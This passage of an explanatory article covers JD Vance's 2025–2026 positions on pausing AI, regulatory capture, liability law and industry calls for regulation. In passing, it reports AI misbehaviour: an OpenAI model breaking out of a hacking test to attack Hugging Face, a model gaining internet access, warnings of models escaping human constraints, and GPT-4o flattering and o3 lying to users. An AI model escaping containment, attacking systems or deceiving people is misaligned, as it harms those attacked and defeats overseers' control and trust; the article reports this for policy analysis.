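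He also said the Paris speech was a break with the "safetyism" of the Biden administration and of Europe. In his view, governments terrified of AI's problems would get the worst of them and none of the benefits. He acknowledged problems, including consumer protection, data privacy and censorship. He did not list loss of control, though he had told Douthat two months earlier that he had read AI 2027.

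### The hope he placed in the Church

After answering the question about a pause, Vance told Douthat that the American government was "not equipped to provide moral leadership" through the changes AI would bring, at least not full-scale leadership, but that the Catholic Church was. He hoped Pope Leo would make such leadership part of his papacy.

Pope Leo's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, published in May 2026, is about human dignity in the age of AI. A few days before it came out, Vance told reporters he was looking forward to reading it, according to The Dialog's *'Magnifica Humanitas'* (2026). In an NBC interview published on 26 May, he said he had read "bits and pieces" so far and that they sounded "very profound", America Magazine (2026) reported. He praised Leo for rethinking Catholic social teaching for a changed world. Gizmodo's *With the Flames of Hell Licking at His Feet,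 JD Vance Ponders* also quotes him as saying that AI raised deep questions about how people deal with one another, what skills workers need and how countries fight wars, and that the Church was best placed to lead on them.

This fits his concern about loneliness and chatbots, where much depends on what people come to think is a good life. It helps less with the pause, because a pope can urge both governments to show restraint but cannot inspect a Chinese data centre. The Vatican might conceivably help bring the two sides together. Vance had told Beck that it was already playing a constructive part in talks between Russia and Ukraine, though he did not suggest that it do the same for AI.

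### Pauses and proposals in 2026

Kokotajlo answered the China problem in July 2026 with *AI 2040: Plan A*, which recommends a deal between the major powers to avoid a race to superintelligence. The United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries keep developing AI, but slowly. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that the transition should take many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of one. This would give researchers more time to work on keeping control of AI and governments more time to deal with job losses and concentrated power. The plan is close to the joint pause in the table, and its verification addresses Vance's worry but does not remove it. In *AI 2027*, the diplomats' technical means of checking compliance are almost ready, but the talks still fail because neither side wants to be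 seen giving in or fully trusts the checks.

Meanwhile, two American companies paused some training on their own. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It had also announced a two-week pause in some of its training in August. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued.

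These decisions show that a leading company can stop for a while without waiting for China, but they provide little evidence about a pause long enough to change the race. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's research group, estimated in December that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. A company that pauses alone gains some time to fix its own systems, but its competitors keep working.

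There is also a little new evidence on whether China would join a pause. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay does not bind the Chinese government, and a country that is behind has its own reasons to want its rival to slow down. But the essay makes it harder to assume that Beijing would refuse to talk. Vance had already rejected a slowdown in September.

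## Vance's reply to AI companies that ask for regulation

Before he became vice president, Vance already distrusted AI companies that ask for safety rules. At a Senate hearing on 11 July 2024, four days before Donald Trump chose him as running mate, he said that the chief executives of large technology companies often came to Congress, described the "terrible safety dangers" of AI and urged quick regulation. He worried that if Congress acted "under duress from the current incumbents", the rules would benefit those companies instead of American consumers.

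Nicholas Welch quoted the remark in a profile for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. He noted that Vance also supported open-source AI and wanted to break up Google, which some reporters thought contradicted his wish for looser AI rules. The positions are consistent if Vance mainly fears that a few companies will dominate, since he thinks heavy regulation protects large firms and antitrust law weakens them. According to Newsquawk's *US VP Vance says we are trying to lower interest rates*, he thinks the biggest AI risk is a "hyper-monopolist" that controls the field and influences government.

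Vance briefly repeated the argument about safety rules in Paris. In September 2026 he used it against companies that had just asked the government to slow them down.

### The calls he was answering

By then the administration had come close to regulating frontier models. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because the model was so good at hacking. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described officials who had sneered at AI safety a year earlier and were now reconsidering. On 19 May Vance stood in for the White House press secretary and previewed an executive order on AI safety, according to Wichita Liberty's *JD Vance White House Briefing* (2026). The administration was considering a 90-day government review of new models before release. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, reported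 that Trump weakened the proposal after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and industry leaders warned that three months was a very long time in frontier AI.

That summer an OpenAI model broke out of a test of its hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, a podcast episode recorded in early August, covers the attack and *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter in favour of slower AI development. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, signed the letter. He said he had a temporary slowdown in mind, and that progress would still be much faster than it was then. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not sign. Zvi Mowshowitz, the guest on the episode, thought Altman's name might have made the letter less effective.

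In September the chief executives asked for regulation themselves. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned and warned that AI "could kill us by the end of the decade". On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that people might lose control of AI and that companies should develop models more slowly. He proposed independent oversight of how companies develop models, regulation of the whole industry, and a global agreement. Altman, Elon Musk and the heads of Microsoft and Google DeepMind backed him, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) in *万斯称AI公司主动寻求监管像“特洛伊木马”，特朗普拒绝放缓AI发展* (2026).

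On 14 September, President Trump called concerns about AI risks a "hoax" and efforts to limit AI part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"* (2026). He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel", as Sunil (2026) reported in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*.

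### The Trojan horse and Frankenstein

The same day, reporters asked Vance about the weekend's calls to pause AI. He said the administration was concerned but wanted to "regulate smartly". He felt "a little bit weird" about so many frontier companies "begging the government to regulate them". He said it felt "like a bit of a Trojan horse", so the government had to be careful. IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026) noted that Vance named no company and did not explain what he thought the companies would gain. His Senate remarks suggest it was protection from competitors.

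Vance's reply was milder than Trump's. Trump had just said that the president was enough, whereas Vance treated regulation as something a government might sensibly do, though he proposed no particular rule. He said that AI obviously had risks, and that Congress and the White House should ideally agree on any regulation so that it would last. He also wanted the United States to stay ahead of China.

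Within two days he made a different argument on the *All-In* podcast. He asked why the people at the frontier of AI were saying they had built "Frankenstein" and wanted a "one-world governance structure" to deal with it. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he told them, adding that if it was too late, they should build defences. He also complained that Anthropic's newest models had produced a hacking tool while companies desperate to defend themselves against it could not get access, according to Times of Oman's *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026).

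In the same interview, Vance largely cleared Amodei of the Trojan horse charge. He said he did not know Amodei well, but everyone told him that Amodei was earnest and that his position was "not about regulatory capture". The suspicion still applies to the other companies, or to the rules themselves, which might help Anthropic even if Amodei does not intend it. Vance's complaint about Frankenstein does not depend on anyone's motives. He was saying that a company that makes something dangerous is responsible for it and should not hand the problem to the government.

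That is a reasonable demand, but it does not solve the companies' main problem, which is that a company that stops alone falls behind rivals that carry on. Vance had raised the same problem about China in 2025. If it is a good reason for a country not to stop alone, it is also a reason for a company to want a rule that binds its competitors too.

Vance also seems to concede some danger in his remark about Frankenstein. He phrased it conditionally and was partly mocking the companies' own description of what they had made. But he spoke of the hacking tool as a real threat, and the advice to build defences only makes sense if there is something to defend against.

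### How safety rules can serve large companies

Regulatory capture occurs when established firms shape regulation in ways that serve them and burden their competitors. It can happen without bribery or even bad faith. A government that wants to regulate a new technology needs expertise, and most of the experts work for the leading companies. Those companies naturally recommend the practices they already follow. Once these become law, the leaders have little to change, while a newcomer has to hire lawyers, testers and compliance staff before it can sell anything. Some newcomers give up or sell themselves to a larger firm. The leaders then face less competition and have more money to influence the next set of rules.

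A fixed cost can burden a small company far more than a large one. If complying with a safety law costs $10 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it on compliance. A start-up with $50 million in revenue spends 20%, which could easily put it out of business.

People outside the administration share this worry. The Patriot Post's *Why Are AI Companies Begging Washington to Regulate Them?* (2026), from a conservative site, argues that rules can favor the companies that help write them. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for saying that AI needed no regulation, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. After Vance's Paris speech, Brundage, who supports safety regulation, agreed with him that people should be wary of industry capture. He also shared some of Vance's concerns about bureaucracy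 and overly broad rules in the EU AI Act, though he thought the drafts of its code of practice were becoming fairly reasonable.

### The thresholds in California and New York

The two best-known American laws on frontier AI are designed to avoid this problem by exempting small companies from their main duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. It defines a large frontier developer as a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with its affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also applies to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These developers must publish safety frameworks and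 report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incident reports in California. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation.

In the example above, the start-up with $50 million in revenue would no longer have to pay the $10 million. This is a strong answer to the simplest form of Vance's argument, because leading companies that wanted to crush small competitors would probably not choose a law that exempts those competitors.

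But such laws can still entrench the leaders. A company that grows to $600 million in revenue would suddenly have to spend about 1.7% of it on compliance, roughly 33 times the share that the $20 billion company spends. The leaders already have safety frameworks, so the law requires less new work from them than from a fast-growing challenger. Legislators can also lower a threshold later, or add duties harder to meet than publishing a document.

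A burden of 1.7% probably wouldn't keep a successful company out of the market, so the danger of regulatory capture from these two laws seems fairly small. It could be larger for what Amodei proposed in September, because independent oversight of development gives the overseer the power to approve or block it, and companies would have good reason to seek the overseer's favor. A slowdown that limited how capable any model may be would hold back the leaders first and let others catch up, while one that slowed every company by the same proportion would keep the leaders ahead for longer.

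### Whether the motive matters

Even if Vance is right about the companies' motives, the risks could still be real. A company that sells smoke alarms profits from the fear of fire, but fire is still dangerous. If AI companies would ask for regulation whether or not their models were dangerous, because the rules would help them either way, then their request is not evidence of danger or of safety. A sensible official would ignore it and judge the risks on other evidence.

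There is other evidence to consider. Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic to issue his warning, and many scientists with no stake in the leading companies had said similar things. The attack on Hugging Face is a different kind of evidence because it was an event, not a prediction. Mowshowitz did not think the model had set out to defy anyone. He said it would quickly have given the right answer if asked whether the attack served its user, but it did not check this on its own. He blamed OpenAI for astonishing carelessness, since the test environment had internet access and nobody checked on it for a week, but he thought the most important failure was that the model attempted the attack.

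Commercial interests can also motivate opposition to regulation. Sacks and other industry figures helped persuade Trump to weaken the review of new models, and Basu reported that Sacks had blessed a campaign of more than $100 million for the 2026 midterms to advance Trump's AI agenda and punish candidates who want tougher rules. If Vance distrusts companies that ask for regulation because they might profit from it, he should be just as suspicious of investors and companies that might make money if AI is left unregulated.

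### Which dangers he accepts

In an interview with the Christian podcaster Bryce Crawford on 2 September, Vance raised worries about AI that had little to do with regulation. He said that some of what AI companies were doing gave off "really, really weird spiritual dark energy". His example was a burial ceremony for a retired AI model, which made him very uncomfortable. He also called asking AI for marital advice "kind of satanic". Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) reports that he had told Air Force Academy graduates earlier in the year that humans, not machines, must make life-and-death decisions.

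These eccentric-sounding remarks continue the worry about chatbots and private life that he had raised with Douthat. They also show that, although he is enthusiastic about AI, he thinks it can seriously harm people who use it exactly as its makers intended.

After a White House meeting with technology leaders at the end of the month, Vance complained of "doomerism" and said that many Americans heard about AI and thought of Skynet, with machines seizing nuclear weapons and robots killing people. "That's actually not gonna happen," he said, but careless developers could make products that did not work or that hurt people. He thought the most obvious danger so far was the ability of frontier models to help hackers break into systems, according to IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026).

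Vance accepts that AI can help criminals and hostile states, that careless companies can release harmful products, that one company might become too powerful, and that chatbots can damage private life. He dismisses the risk of a machine takeover, but he gave no reason for being so certain and described the danger in its most cinematic form. Amodei and Altman had warned less specifically that people might lose control of AI. The attack on Hugging Face falls somewhere between these two dangers, since no human attacker directed it and no robots took part. Vance could call it a careless company's faulty product, a description that fits the incident well enough but would also fit a much worse one.

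### Liability and competition before new rules

Instead of a "massive new regulatory regime," Vance proposed starting with what had worked before: competition between companies and existing product liability law, which lets people sue the maker of a defective product. If that failed, the government could build on it. He accepted that regulation could make people safer and be compatible with innovation, if legislators were careful and deliberate.

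Vance's position here is surprisingly close to that of Mowshowitz, one of his harshest critics. Mowshowitz opposes laws that tell companies how to train their models, because governments are too slow to undo a bad requirement. He would rather hold developers strictly liable, perhaps even criminally, when an AI system does something that would be a crime if a person did it intentionally. Liability also addresses Vance's worry about regulatory capture fairly well, because a start-up pays only if it does harm. But Mowshowitz wants much stronger liability than Vance has endorsed, and he would also restrict training runs and the computing power companies can use on unreleased models.

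Liability works less well as the possible harm grows. A company worth $1 billion that causes $100 billion of damage can pay at most 1% of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. Courts also act only after the harm is done. Liability therefore suits the dangers Vance accepts as real much better than the one he rejects, which is that people will lose control of AI. His case for trying liability first is only as strong as his confidence that AI will stay under control.

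Competition is a more doubtful safeguard, because customers don't always abandon a company whose products fail them. Mowshowitz gave two examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered its users absurdly, and some still demand its return. Its o3 model lied often, but people used it anyway because it was smarter than the alternatives. Competition also encourages companies to hurry. Mowshowitz wanted an exemption from antitrust law so that AI companies could test each other's models and agree on safety measures. That would be awkward for Vance, who wants to use antitrust law more.

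Vance argued that "the best weapon against cyber offense is good cyber defense", and that technology companies should have better tools to protect their systems. This is sensible, but a model that finds flaws for a defender can find the same flaws for an attacker, which is why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. Wider access would help more companies repair their software, but it would also make criminals more likely to obtain the model. The best policy is probably to give defenders a head start, and the dispute is about how many of them to include and how soon.

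Commentators disagreed about how seriously to take Vance's more cautious remarks. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, called them a "half-skeptical act" and a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trumpism. A political motive is plausible, but Vance had been making his argument about incumbents since his time in the Senate.

Vance now has a formal role in AI policy. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, among its members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). AI companies have kept asking for regulation. In early December Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted two Axios journalists who thought the companies did not trust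 themselves or each other in an unregulated race. The site's editor replied that perhaps the companies just wanted to block new competitors.
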